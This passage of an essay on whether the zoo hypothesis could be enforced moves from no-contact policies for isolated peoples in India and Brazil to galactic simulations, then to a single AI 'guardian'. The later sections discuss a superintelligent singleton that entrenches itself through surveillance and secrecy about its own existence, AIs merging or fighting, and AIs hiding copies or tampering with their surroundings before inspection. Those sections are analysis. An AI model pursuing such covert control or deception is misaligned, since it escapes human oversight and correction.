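The regulation of 1956 also covers the Jarawa, who live on larger islands of the same archipelago, close to Indian settlers. The government helped end their isolation. According to Hindustan Times' *Andaman administration to set up primary schools for Jarawa children*, the administration took in a 21-year-old Jarawa man named Enmei with a badly broken ankle in April 1996, treated him, and returned him to his settlement that October. An official describes this as the start of mutual trust. The administration now plans to open four primary schools for Jarawa children in the 2027–28 school year.

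Setting Enmei's broken ankle was about as benign as contact can be, yet it had a far greater effect than Chau's mission or Polyakov's whistle. Enmei went home having seen for himself what outsiders could offer, and the following year Jarawa began coming out of the forest to meet settlers. The case is awkward for anyone who would enforce non-interference for the good of the protected people, because leaving Enmei untreated would have been hard to defend on that ground.

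Once the two populations were meeting, the administration had to restrict the local economy. In 2007 it declared a buffer zone of up to five kilometres around the Jarawa reserve and banned commerce and tourism there. Down To Earth's *Tourism to be prohibited in Jarawa reserve* reports that the Calcutta High Court struck the order down because the regulation provided only for reserved areas, not buffer zones. The court was doing its ordinary job of checking the administration's powers, but its ruling left the reserve without a buffer for some years. The government changed the law in 2012 to close the gap. Local officials have also taken bribes from tourists who wanted to spend time with the Jarawa, according to CTV News.

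The government also plans to spend at least $9 billion on bases, a port and the main city in the archipelago, according to CTV News. Manish Chandi, a researcher who has worked with the islands' tribes for decades, says the threats to both isolated and contacted peoples include large development projects, illegal fishing and misinformed welfare policies that make them less self-sufficient (Mongabay, *India's isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar*, 2026). If he is right, the government is one of the larger sources of pressure on the people it protects by keeping strangers off North Sentinel.

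### Brazil's no-contact policy

Brazil's government sought contact with isolated groups for much of the twentieth century before it adopted a no-contact rule. Its agents left machetes and cooking pots in the forest to draw the groups out, often ahead of a new road. They made contact with the Panará in 1973, during construction of a highway through Panará land. Disease killed most of the Panará within two years, and in 1975 the government flew the 79 survivors to a reserve elsewhere. In 1987 field officers of FUNAI, the federal Indigenous agency, persuaded it to change its policy. One of the best known of these officers, Sydney Possuelo, had led contact expeditions himself. Under the new policy, FUNAI would locate isolated groups, keep others off their land, and initiate contact only if a group's survival depended on it.

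FUNAI enforces the policy with small teams, mostly at river posts, that control who travels upstream. The teams also search for footprints and abandoned camps, and fly over the forest to look for gardens and houses. Where an isolated group lives on land that the state has not yet formally recognized as Indigenous, FUNAI can issue a temporary order against entry. These orders lapse unless the agency renews them, so an official can weaken the protection by doing nothing.

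Missionaries broke the no-contact policy almost at once. In 1987 the New Tribes Mission, an American evangelical organization, set up a base among the Zo'é in the northern Amazon, and epidemics followed. FUNAI enforced the policy by expelling the missionaries in 1991, but by then many Zo'é had died and their isolation was over.

Loggers and miners usually aren't trying to meet anyone. In 2014 Brazil's federal government sent soldiers and police to clear loggers and settlers from the territory of the Awá in the eastern Amazon, where some families still avoid all contact. The territory of the Yanomami, on the Venezuelan border, is also home to at least one isolated group, and by 2022 some 20,000 gold miners were working there illegally. The government declared a health emergency there in January 2023 and began expelling the miners. A mining camp is easier to find than an inflatable boat that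 lands and leaves in five minutes, because the camp needs fuel, aircraft and buyers for its gold. Camps survive because removing them is expensive and many people profit from them.

People responsible for enforcing no-contact rules have sometimes undermined them and sometimes been victims of violence. In 2020 FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, put Ricardo Lopes Dias, a former missionary with the New Tribes Mission, in charge of its unit for isolated peoples. Prosecutors challenged the appointment in court, and the government removed him later that year. Bruno Pereira, who had run the same unit until 2019, later helped Indigenous patrols in the Javari Valley, near the border with Peru. Men involved in illegal fishing killed him and the British journalist Dom Phillips there in June 2022.

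Brazil also has no power beyond its borders. In June 2014 a few members of an isolated group walked up to a village in the state of Acre, near Peru, and made contact. They described violent attacks by outsiders, which probably took place in Peru. Several of them caught influenza, and a government medical team treated them. No rule imposed on outsiders could have prevented this contact, because the protected people chose it, although the violence may have left them little choice.

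A people can die out even while their isolation is protected. Ranchers and their gunmen are thought to have killed most of one small group in the state of Rondônia during the 1980s and 1990s. FUNAI found a single survivor in the mid-1990s. For a quarter of a century, the agency restricted entry to the forest around him and watched from a distance. He refused every approach, and in August 2022 officials found him, the last of his people, dead in his hammock.

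### Counting people whom nobody may meet

A 2025 Survival International survey found good evidence of 196 uncontacted peoples in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, has long worked with a list of 114 reports of isolated groups and treats only 28 as confirmed. The counts differ largely because the two organizations use different standards of proof. FUNAI confirms a group after its own teams have collected physical evidence, while Survival also relies on Indigenous organizations and other researchers. Survival raises money and political support for these peoples, so a high count of threatened groups helps its case. A government that confirms a group must then keep ranchers and mining companies off the group's land, which gives it a reason to delay confirmation.

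The rule itself causes part of the uncertainty, because officials who may not approach a people cannot easily count them. The minister who spoke to India's parliament in 2019 gave the Sentinelese population as 50, but most news reports say about 150. Officials are considering a "non-invasive thermal census" for the 2027 census, according to The Week's *Census in Andaman Tribal Affairs Ministry may go for 'non-invasive thermal census'* (2025). If an epidemic killed half the islanders, the Indian authorities might not find out for some time, so they would have trouble telling whether a past intrusion had been harmless.

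The counts also leave out peoples whom breaches destroyed or brought out of isolation. The Zo'é and the Panará, for example, are no longer listed as isolated because outsiders succeeded in contacting them. Today's list therefore makes isolation look more durable than it is. North Sentinel shows that a no-contact rule can survive several separate intrusions, but it has unusual advantages. Open sea surrounds it, the visitors came in ones and twos, and its people are willing to kill intruders.

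### Separation and secrecy

All of these peoples know that there is an outside world. Most have seen aircraft, and many have metal tools from elsewhere or remember attacks by strangers. India and Brazil protect these peoples' separation by keeping outsiders and their diseases away. The zoo hypothesis and the hidden guardian also require secrecy, so the protected society must not learn that outsiders exist.

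A society can often return to isolation after a breach. If an intruder leaves North Sentinel before infecting anybody, life there can go on much as before, and the Indian government's own visits, which it stopped after 1991, did not end the island's isolation. But people cannot be made to forget what they have learned. If the Sentinelese had believed they were alone in the world, their first sight of a ship would have ended that belief, even if the ship then left. The number of intrusions North Sentinel has survived is therefore a poor guide to how many a secret zoo could survive.

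Secrecy is less demanding than separation in one respect, because a visitor whom nobody notices does not break it, even if the visitor leaves measles behind. Otherwise it is much harder to enforce. The Sentinelese can help defend their separation because they know that strangers exist, but people who did not know could not watch for them. The enforcer also could not patrol in plain view. After the tsunami of December 2004, a helicopter flew over North Sentinel to check on the islanders, and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at it. The flight was compatible with India's rule but would have breached a rule of secrecy.

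## Whether the first civilization could enforce the rule

India can keep most visitors away from North Sentinel because it controlled the surrounding sea before they set out. Defenders of the zoo hypothesis have suggested that the first civilization in the galaxy might similarly have had enough time alone to set the rules for everyone who came later. This would explain why thousands of independent species agreed about Earth, since they would all have learned the rule from the same source or faced the same enforcer.

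This is Bracewell's "pre-emptive civilization", but he drew a different conclusion from it. His 1982 paper, *Preemption of the Galaxy by the first advanced civilization*, starts from Earth's history, in which a single travelling, tool-using species spread to every territory that could support it in far less time than it had taken to evolve. If the same holds in the Galaxy, the first such species should spread everywhere before a second evolves. Since humans have met nobody, Bracewell thought they might be the first. Defenders of the zoo hypothesis accept his point about timing but suppose that the first travellers are already here and hiding.

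### How long the first civilization might be alone

Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, tried to estimate the length of this head start using Monte Carlo simulation. He considered the possibility that all civilizations follow the lead of one distinguished predecessor. He drew each civilization's arrival time at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and recorded the gap between the first arrival and the second, repeating this many times to see the spread of results.

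When arrival times follow a bell curve, most civilizations arrive near the middle and the earliest ones are far apart. According to Forgan's 2011 paper, which repeated the exercise, Hair found that the first civilization could be alone in the Galaxy for up to 300 million years. Hair ran each set-up 100 times, while Forgan ran them 10,000 times. In the set-up Forgan illustrates, with 10,000 civilizations, the longest gap was about 2 billion years.

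Long gaps like these are to be expected. The five set-ups have between 100 and 10,000 civilizations, with arrival times centred on 13 billion years after the Big Bang and a standard deviation of between 650 million and 1.5 billion years. Standard formulas for the extremes of a bell curve give an average first gap of between about 160 million and 540 million years, depending on the set-up. Adding civilizations shortens the gap only slowly. With the widest spread, going from 100 civilizations to 10,000 reduces the average from about 540 million years to about 370 million.

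Brakke (1998), in *Statistics of Space Aliens*, had reached a similar result with a different model of how technological civilizations evolve. He concluded that the first civilization would probably have time to colonize the whole Galaxy before a second arose, even if trillions of star systems would eventually produce one.

Hair's argument is weakest in assuming that the times at which civilizations emerge follow a bell curve. Forgan defends this assumption because many separate factors determine when a civilization emerges, and by the central limit theorem the sum of many independent influences tends towards a Gaussian. But the theorem is most reliable near the middle of the distribution, and the gap between the first two civilizations depends entirely on the early tail. If something had kept the whole Galaxy lifeless until a certain date, the earliest civilizations might have followed one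 another closely. Wright and colleagues discuss one candidate, gamma-ray bursts, which may have sterilized large parts of the young Galaxy at intervals about as long as a species would need to colonize it. Forgan doubts that bursts could have synchronized the whole Galaxy, since each sterilizes planets within a few thousand parsecs at most (a parsec is 3.26 light years), and astronomers dispute even that.

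### Forgan's hegemony parameter

A long head start helps only if the first civilization can reach the others. Forgan objected that Hair had left out distance. Influence cannot travel faster than light, so if a civilization arises on the far side of the Galaxy before any signal from the first one has arrived, it will develop its own customs, including its own views about contacting primitive planets.

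He therefore defined a number, H, for each civilization and the next one to arise:

H = c²(Δt)² − d²

Here c is the speed of light, Δt is the time between the two arrivals and d is the distance between them. A civilization "arrives" when it builds its first radio telescope or something equivalent. When H is positive, the earlier civilization's signals can reach the later one before it arrives. When H is zero, they reach it just as it arrives, and when H is negative, they reach it afterward. Physicists use the same expression, the space-time interval, to decide whether one event could have influenced another.

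Forgan used H to test whether what he called the chain of culture, in which each civilization influences the next, could hold without any single civilization lasting long enough to maintain it. The chain breaks if any value of H is negative.

Forgan's simplest model scattered civilizations at random in a flat ring between 7 and 9 kiloparsecs from the centre of the Galaxy, roughly the region thought most suitable for complex life. A kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years, and the Sun is about 8 kiloparsecs out. Arrival times came from Hair's five bell curves and did not depend on position. In the 10,000 runs of each set-up, H swung rapidly between positive and negative values of about the same size, with an average consistent with zero. Forgan concluded that the chain broke repeatedly, and that these results appeared to rule out total hegemony, in which one culture influences everyone who comes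 after it.

He then used a richer model that simulated the ages, masses and chemical composition of the Galaxy's stars, gave some of them planets, and followed how life developed there. Astronomers think the inner parts of the Galaxy became rich in heavy elements earlier, so arrival time and position were weakly related. He ran the model 30 times with strict conditions for complex life, which produced a sparse "Rare Earth" galaxy, and also with looser conditions, which produced a crowded one. Gaps in the sparse galaxy reached about 300 million years, yet every run contained at least one negative H. In the crowded galaxy the typical gap was less than a million years, and H was negative for most of the galaxy's history.

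### A problem with the units

Forgan measured distance in kiloparsecs and time in millions of years. Light travels about 307 kiloparsecs in a million years, so c is about 307 in these units. He reports that H was about 2,000 in the early phases of the sparse galaxy, and takes this to mean that each civilization could signal the next for about 50 million years before it arrived. But the square root of 2,000 is about 45, and dividing that by 307 gives only 0.15 million years. His figure is consistent with dividing by about 1 instead, as if light took a million years to cross one kiloparsec.

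Even 0.15 million years is an upper limit, because √H divided by c equals the lead time only if the two civilizations are in the same place. For a given H, the lead shrinks as the distance between them grows. A lead of 50 million years would require an H of at least 235 million, and a lead of 300 million years would require an H of more than 8 billion.

The mistake, if it is one, seems to affect more than this one sentence. In the ring model no two civilizations can be more than 18 kiloparsecs apart, so H can never fall below −324. It has no such upper limit. At the peak of the model with 10,000 civilizations and a spread of 1.5 billion years, the average gap is about 0.38 million years, during which light travels 115 kiloparsecs, and H for such a pair is roughly 13,000. The positive values should therefore be much larger than the negative ones, but Forgan found them about equal.

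How often would the chain really break? The average distance between two random points in the ring is about 10 kiloparsecs, which light crosses in about 33,000 years. Calling this time τ, the number of civilizations N and the standard deviation of arrival times σ, the expected number of broken links per run is approximately

N²τ / (2σ√π).

| Civilizations | Spread of arrivals (σ, million years) | Expected broken links per run |
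|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | about 600 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 900 |
| 10,000 | 650 | about 1,400 |

All of these corrections are new calculations from the paper's formula and settings. Nobody has refereed them, and they should be weighed accordingly. Cambridge University Press's web page for Forgan's article shows no erratum, and a search found no published comment on the units.

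If the corrections are right, the conclusion about crowded galaxies still stands. With 1,000 civilizations the chain would hold in only about one run in 500, and with 10,000 it would never hold. The conclusion about sparse galaxies fails in the ring model, where about 94% of runs with 100 civilizations would have no break. The richer model is harder to judge. In its crowded version, light can cross the inhabited region several times in a gap of half a million years, so H should not be negative for most of history, although some links would surely break. The sparse runs may or may not all still contain a break, depending on how many very short gaps each has, and finding out would require rerunning the model.

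Forgan's basic objection also still holds, since nothing can influence a civilization before light has had time to reach it. But a broken link between two successive civilizations matters less if the first civilization still exists. Suppose the 500th civilization arises 20,000 light years from the 501st and only 10,000 years before it. When the 501st arises, nothing from the 500th can have reached it yet, but signals from the first may have been reaching its planet for hundreds of millions of years.

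Forgan acknowledged that one civilization could repair the chain wherever it broke, provided it arose early and lasted an extremely long time. He thought this improbable, so he called the zoo hypothesis a "soft" solution to the Fermi paradox, one that holds only under special conditions. But he also said that nothing conclusive is known about how long civilizations last, so he is assuming the improbability, which his models do not measure.

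### One club or several

Forgan returned to the problem in 2016 and asked how many separate groups of civilizations would form. He placed the civilizations in a wider zone, between 6 and 10 kiloparsecs from the centre and 2 kiloparsecs thick, with more of them near the inner edge. He gave each one a limited lifetime as well as an arrival time, and drew both from bell curves.

The first civilization to emerge led the first group, and Forgan tested every later one against it. A newcomer joined if the leader's signal could reach its planet before the newcomer emerged, and if the two could communicate before either went extinct. The earliest civilization that failed this test led a new group, and Forgan repeated the process with the rest until every civilization belonged to a group. A single group would be Bracewell's "Galactic Club", and several would be "Galactic Cliques". Forgan ran the model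 30 times for each combination of settings.

With lifetimes of 100,000 years, the result depended heavily on how closely the arrivals were bunched. When the standard deviation of arrival times was 100 million years, hardly any civilizations were connected, and there were as many groups as civilizations until the total passed about 300. When it was 1 million years, the number of groups fell to about three once there were more than 1,000 civilizations. Hair had wanted a wide spread of arrivals so that the first civilization would have plenty of time alone, but in Forgan's model a narrow spread led to fewer groups.

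Forgan next fixed the number of civilizations at 500 and varied their lifetimes. In his results, a single club formed only when civilizations lasted, on average, more than about 250,000 years after becoming able to communicate. He puts this threshold at 1 million years in his conclusion and at "several millions of years" in his abstract.

The figure in the abstract fits the rules of the model best. If 500 arrival times have a standard deviation of 1 million years, the first and last are about 6 million years apart. A leader that lasted 250,000 years would have died out long before most of the others appeared, so it could not communicate with them. The earlier result of three groups is hard to explain for the same reason. In that case, 1,000 civilizations would arrive over some 6.5 million years, and if each leader lasted 100,000 years, it would take dozens of groups to include them all. Forgan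 may have applied the lifetime condition more loosely than he describes. Either way, the exact thresholds deserve less confidence than the general finding that short-lived civilizations do not form one club.

The grouping method also leaves out influence that spreads through followers, because a newcomer has to be connected to the leader itself. If a civilization arises after the leader has died, Forgan counts it as an outsider, even if it has spent its whole history listening to one of the leader's followers. His 2011 model included only influence passed from each civilization to the next, and his 2016 model included only influence coming directly from a leader. A real tradition could spread in both ways, so both models probably make the Galaxy look more divided than it would be.

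But civilizations that are mortal and far apart are likely to be divided, which would make the zoo harder to maintain. The cliques in Forgan's model overlapped in space, and the largest stretched across the whole zone. Earth's neighbours could belong to several cliques, so one that wanted to leave humanity alone might not have the region to itself. Forgan notes that cliques may later meet and negotiate, or drift together as the stars move. A clique that took its treaties seriously could also abandon them as new members joined. If a uniform policy did emerge, he thought it had most likely been imposed, "perhaps against the wishes or interests of the Galactic community".

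### A first civilization that does not die

Forgan concluded in 2016 that even one ancient, long-lived civilization would fail to unite the Galaxy. This is the most important claim for judging whether a single superintelligence could succeed, because a machine with spare parts and backup copies might last indefinitely.

The claim rests on runs in which lifetimes were short on average but varied widely, so a few civilizations lasted much longer than the rest. These runs still produced a fairly large number of groups, which Forgan took to mean that distance was the main obstacle. But the long-lived civilizations appear at random points in the sequence, so the first civilization is not guaranteed to be one of them or to outlast everyone else. The runs did not test a first civilization that never dies.

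The zone is 20 kiloparsecs, or about 65,000 light years, across. If the first civilization starts signalling when it arises and never stops, its signals will have reached every star in the zone after about 65,000 years. Any civilization that arises later joins its group, since the first civilization never dies and so always meets the lifetime condition. Only a civilization that arises within those 65,000 years, and far enough away that the signals haven't yet reached it, can stay outside the group.

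Such near-simultaneous arrivals are rare. With 500 civilizations and the tightest bunching Forgan tried, a standard deviation of 1 million years in arrival times, a second civilization would arise out of the first one's reach in roughly one run in ten. With a standard deviation of 100 million years, this would happen in about one run in a thousand. An undying first civilization would therefore almost always produce a single club by Forgan's definition, and a wide spread of arrivals would make this more likely, as Hair had supposed. The two men disagreed about the spread mainly because they made different assumptions about lifetimes. Civilizations that die out have to arise close together to meet at all, whereas a first civilization that never dies benefits from a long time alone.

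### Hearing a rule and having to obey it

Forgan's definition of a group is loose, because it requires only that newcomers can receive the leader's signals. A society that grows up listening to an older one may well adopt its customs, but it may also ignore, misunderstand or rebel against them. If the younger society decides to send a message to Earth, an elder 30,000 light years from it will not find out for 30,000 years, and a reprimand will take another 30,000 to arrive. Unless the elder has weapons that work over such distances, it can influence newcomers through its signals but cannot stop them.

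Spreading the rule by signal also conflicts with the rule itself. In Hair's scheme, as Forgan describes it, the first civilization is present at the beginning of the others and guides them towards a common culture, but the non-interference rule forbids such contact with young societies. If the first civilization broadcast its policy to every planet in time for that planet's first radio telescope, the broadcast would have reached Earth too, and humans have had radio telescopes since the 1930s without hearing it. The first civilization could leave Earth out, but if it treats all young societies the way it supposedly treats humanity, none of them will hear the rule until they are mature. Before then, they can build transmitters and ships without knowing the rule exists, so someone has to be close enough to stop them.

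Getting close enough to enforce the rule takes longer than sending a signal. Forgan adapted H by replacing the speed of light with the speed of a spacecraft, and he concluded that hegemony would be essentially impossible in his sparse galaxy if it required physical presence. As a lower limit, he used a human spacecraft's speed of about a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, a craft with a head start of 300 million years could travel only 3,000 light years. The conclusion does not apply to faster craft, such as probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, which could cross the 65,000 light years of Forgan's later zone in 650,000 years.

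They might stop on the way to build more of themselves. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer, 2024) estimates that settlers would take about 26 million years to cross the Galaxy if they moved at a tenth of the speed of light between planets four light years apart and spent 1,000 years establishing each colony. Nearly all of that time would be spent at the stops. Wright and colleagues mention other estimates, ranging from about a million years to about 100 million.

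The next table compares these times with the head start in Hair's model, assuming 10,000 civilizations and a spread of 1.5 billion years. The percentages come from a rough calculation based on that model, and neither Hair nor Forgan published them.

| Means of reaching every star | Time needed | Chance that a second civilization arises first |
|---|---|---|
| Radio signals | 65,000 years | 0.02% |
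| Probes at a tenth of light speed, without stops | 650,000 years | 0.2% |
| Settlers who stop at each colony | 26 million years | 6% |
| A slow expansion | 100 million years | 23% |

If the bell curve is anywhere near right, the first civilization could probably have agents everywhere before it had any rivals. A second civilization that arose during the expansion would not necessarily defeat the plan, because the first might still reach it while it was young and weak.

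A civilization that expands for its own reasons may not go everywhere. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer simulated competing civilizations on 200 habitable planets, where each colony could settle its nearest neighbour once its population and technology had passed certain thresholds. The dominant civilizations left large gaps where small ones survived. The dominant ones had run out of colonization attempts or of planets within reach, or were surrounded by planets where their colonies kept dying. This is limited evidence about a guardian, since 200 planets is very few for a galaxy and a machine does not need a habitable planet. But it suggests that an enforcer would have to cover the whole Galaxy deliberately, including places it had no other use for.

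The coverage would also have to be dense. Suppose the nearest guard post is 50 light years from a civilization that starts transmitting to Earth. The post detects the first transmission after 50 years, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light needs another 500 to get there. By then the civilization has been transmitting for 550 years, and the ship cannot recall those messages. To prevent the first one, the post has to be in the same planetary system and monitoring the civilization. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer cite an estimate of as many as 300 million potentially habitable planets in the Galaxy, and each of them would need a post.

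Each guard post also has to be strong enough to enforce the rule. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer settle disputes in their simulation with Frederick Lanchester's old model of battle, in which each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of its opponents multiplied by their effectiveness. In their example, 2,000 fighters with an effectiveness of 0.3 defeat 3,000 with an effectiveness of 0.1. Strength in this model grows with the square of numbers but only in proportion to effectiveness, so a guard post outnumbered a thousand to one would have to be a million times as effective to match its opponents. The model is a crude picture of a conflict between a machine and a civilization, but it shows why a small garrison depends on a huge technological lead.

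The first civilization might not keep its lead. Crawford thinks the average civilization would precede humanity by 2.5 billion years, a lead that would make resistance hopeless if technology keeps improving for billions of years. If technology approaches a limit, a newcomer might come close to it within a few thousand years of inventing radio, and the older civilization would have to rely on its numbers and on already being there. The safest time to disarm a newcomer would be before it caught up, while it was still a young society that the rule was supposed to protect.

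The task is smaller if the first civilization cares only about Earth. It could guard the approaches to the Solar System and leave the rest of the Galaxy alone. James Cambias, in his 2024 essays on *The Zoo Hypothesis*, assumes that the keepers or their agents must surround the protected region, either by living all around it or by placing a sphere of guard posts there, perhaps automated ones. This requires less than the total hegemony Forgan tested, because the keepers would need only to be stronger than any defector in one small region, and they could have arrived there long before anyone else. But an outer ring of posts would do little to stop radio messages. Cambias also assumes that the zoo is a secondary project and that the keepers use most of their resources for other things. A determined defector could devote everything it had to getting through, and could spend a million years preparing.

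A first civilization with a post at every inhabited planet could instead watch each society from its beginnings. Every young society would live in a zoo of its own, and the machinery that hid the Galaxy from humans would also stop humans from contacting younger societies. This removes much of the problem of independent defectors, because no society could act away from home before the enforcer noticed it. But if the enforcer ever lets a society travel freely, that society can break the rule, so the enforcer must either trust it or supervise it forever.

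The first civilization in the Galaxy may not be the first in the universe. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes a model in which "ambitious" civilizations arise rarely and at random across the universe and spread outward from their home galaxies in roughly spherical bubbles. How fast they spread depends on their spacecraft and on how long they stop to harvest energy. The first civilization's monopoly in the Milky Way would last only until the nearest bubble arrived from outside, bringing an experienced rival that no guard post had monitored from the start.

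Even without outside rivals, the enforcer would have trouble acting as one agent. A message takes 65,000 years to cross Forgan's zone, and the reply takes just as long. No headquarters could decide in time what to do about a transmitter that a newcomer had just switched on, so each post would need the authority to use force on its own judgment. After millions of years of deciding separately, the posts might come to disagree. Light travels halfway round the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, so a guardian confined to the planet could consult all its parts almost at once, but it would not have had hundreds of millions of years alone to prepare.

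## What a single guardian removes, and what it puts in its place

A guardian on Earth would not face the long delays that might split a galactic enforcer into separate local powers. Its defenders can also claim that it escapes the compliance objection altogether. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent every threat to its supremacy. If a guardian can do that, no defector can succeed against it, however many people or machines want to break the rule.

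### An argument from a definition

This argument is valid, but its conclusion follows from the meaning of "singleton". If a defector overcame the guardian, that would only show that the guardian had never been a singleton. A defender of the zoo hypothesis could argue the same way by defining a "perfect treaty" as one that no civilization can break, but that would not answer Hart. The dispute is about whether a singleton could exist, and for how long.

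Bostrom writes that a singleton might be perpetually stable once formed, if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies enabled it to prevent internal challenges. He also thinks that an agency with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology could use that lead to stop others from catching up. But some technologies, such as more widely used cryptography, could make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control.

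The definition also leaves out the guardian's need for secrecy. A singleton that everybody knows about is still a singleton, and public proof that the guardian exists might not weaken it. Bostrom's other requirement, control over the major features of a domain, comes closer to covering secrecy, but a government can control taxes and territory without controlling what people find out. The guardian would need both a singleton's power and near-complete control over information about its own existence.

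If a guardian formed and lasted, nobody else would have to agree to the non-interference rule, so the number of agents whose restraint matters would fall from n to 1. But the guardian could still change its mind, and the power it uses to prevent disclosures would also let it make one.

### Where the guardian's domain ends

An agency is a singleton only over a particular domain, as Bostrom's example of a world government with alien neighbours implies. He allows that many singletons could exist in the universe, provided they were too far apart to affect each other. A guardian that ruled everything on Earth might therefore be one party among many, with no authority over the others.

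Suppose a civilization 5,000 light-years away sends humans a message. A guardian confined to Earth could not stop the transmission. If a hundred young planets each had a guardian, any guardian that favoured contact could send messages to planets whose guardians wanted silence. The original objection would then apply to the hundred guardians as it did to the hundred civilizations, with the same arithmetic.

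A guardian has one advantage over distant zookeepers because it lives where the messages arrive. If it could control what every observatory recorded, it might not need to silence a transmitter. But it would have to tamper with human science, as Ball feared hidden meddlers would, and controlling the records would not stop a physical probe.

The domain could also become too small because humans leave it. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions. That is short enough for a guardian to supervise a settlement there, but only if it has equipment on Mars. The guardian would have to travel with the settlers or prevent them from becoming independent.

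*UFOs*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, imagines a single power with a larger domain than an earthly guardian's. This very old, stable and centralized civilization has a rule against aggressive expansion. Its representatives come to Earth and show themselves only in brief, impressive glimpses, hoping that humans will obey the rule voluntarily. A single civilization's policy replaces an agreement among many. If such visitors existed, an earthly guardian would be a local authority within their civilization's territory. It could keep humans from learning about aliens only if it could hide the glimpses, or if the visitors agreed to stop showing themselves.

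### De Visscher's merged intelligences

Independent guardians could also merge into one. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, argued that artificial intelligences probably dominate the universe and would merge whenever they met. He wrote that a merged network would contain no rogue entities. He offered this as an answer to the single-defector objection, which he considered the main weakness of the zoo hypothesis.

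To estimate how common such machines are, he used two linked versions of the Drake equation, one for biological intelligences and one for artificial ones. He drew each factor at random from a wide range, multiplied them to get a number of detectable intelligences in the Galaxy, and repeated this at least 100,000 times. The rate of star formation, for example, varied from 1 to 100 stars a year. He assumed that building an artificial intelligence able to communicate between the stars was an additional hurdle, as difficult as learning to communicate between the stars. If one intelligent species in ten managed to communicate, only one in a hundred would build such a machine. But the machines lasted longer, with a median lifetime of a million years in the base case, compared with a thousand for biological intelligences.

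The table shows how often each kind dominated the Milky Way.

| Scenario | Biological | Artificial | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 15.7% | 48.2% | 36.1% |
| Biological intelligences also have a median lifetime of a million years | 29.1% | 48.0% | 22.9% |
| Artificial intelligences have a median lifetime of 100 million years | 3.4% | 75.0% | 21.6% |

De Visscher calls these conclusions very robust, but part of that robustness comes from how he counted runs. He classed a run as dominated by artificial intelligence whenever it produced more than one artificial intelligence in the Galaxy, no matter how many biological ones it also produced, because he expected machines to spread much faster. In the second scenario, the median was about 68 biological intelligences and 0.7 artificial ones, yet the share of runs classed as dominated by artificial intelligence hardly changed. The results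 also depend on life starting fairly easily. When De Visscher assumed that life was extremely rare, about 95% of the simulated galaxies were empty, and artificial intelligences dominated only 3.5%.

The more serious limitation for the compliance objection is that the simulation doesn't model encounters between machines. It estimates how many machines there are, and De Visscher then assumes that they merge because the advantages would far outweigh those of any other strategy. He doesn't calculate those advantages, and he calls this part of the paper "speculative at best".

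The scenario with long-lived machines shows how much depends on the assumption. It has a median of 103 artificial intelligences in the Galaxy. If they stayed independent and each had a 1% chance of breaking the rule, the chance of at least one defection would be 64%. Merging them two at a time until only one remained would take 102 mergers. If each merger had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that all would succeed would be only 36%. A large merged network might improve those odds by overpowering any that refused to join, but it would then be imposing unity by force.

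Merging would also not have the same purpose as a non-interference rule. De Visscher explains the silence mainly by indifference. His machines find humans neither threatening nor useful, and they avoid detectable signals to save resources, not to hide. He also suggests that the network might deliberately leave humanity alone if humans could independently develop an artificial intelligence whose algorithms it would want, waiting until that machine was sophisticated enough to contribute. De Visscher's network would welcome a second superintelligence on Earth as a new member, whereas the guardian would have to treat it as a possible rival.

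### Why two machines might merge

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) gives an economic argument for AIs merging. It compares AIs to companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because managers and employees have interests of their own.

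AIs might avoid those other costs too. Dai's proposal uses utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it. Two AIs with utility functions U₁ and U₂ would build a third whose utility function is

wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where w is the weight they agree to give the first AI's goals. They would then hand over all their information and property to the new machine. Each would have to check the machine only while they were building it, and Dai thought that this would be much easier than finding out what code an existing AI was running. If he was right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

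Suppose two equally strong AIs each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything they own. Each could expect 40% of the original total from fighting. If they could instead merge into a successor that divided its resources evenly between their goals, each could expect 50%, so they should both prefer to merge.

But suppose each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, perhaps because it has weapons the other does not know about. Each then expects 56% from fighting, and no division of 100% can give them both that much. They cannot both be right, but they may have no safe way to find out who is wrong. If an AI reveals its weapons to get a larger weight in the successor, it may also help its rival counter those weapons.

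Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls this an informational problem. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with broad abilities like those of humans.) He gives two other main reasons why rational agents might end up in a conflict that leaves them all worse off. First, they may be unable to commit to peace. For example, a country might attack a rival that is about to become much stronger, because the rival cannot credibly promise restraint. Second, they may commit to incompatible demands before they know what the other side has committed to.

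Clifton thinks advanced AIs may have better remedies than humans do. They could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what was needed for an agreement. They could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which he calls a "value handshake". But AIs may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can build such successors, and an AI that paused to make itself more transparent could fall dangerously behind. Even perfect transparency would not entirely prevent incompatible demands, because some agents would have to commit before knowing what others would do.

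### What each side has to verify

Dai's merger requires each AI to verify that the successor will pursue the agreed goal, that the other AI described its goals and strength honestly, and that the other AI has handed over everything. If either AI kept a hidden copy of itself outside the deal, that copy would be the kind of rogue the merger was supposed to eliminate.

These checks would be easiest if an AI's goals were written down in a short, readable form. Leskelä explains in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that early discussions of AI often imagined machines like this, which could read each other's code. She finds this less compatible with modern methods, which train large, opaque systems without requiring anyone to understand how they think. Even if an AI later redesigned itself to be readable, it might have secretly changed something in its surroundings first, so an inspector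 would have to examine its past as well as its code.

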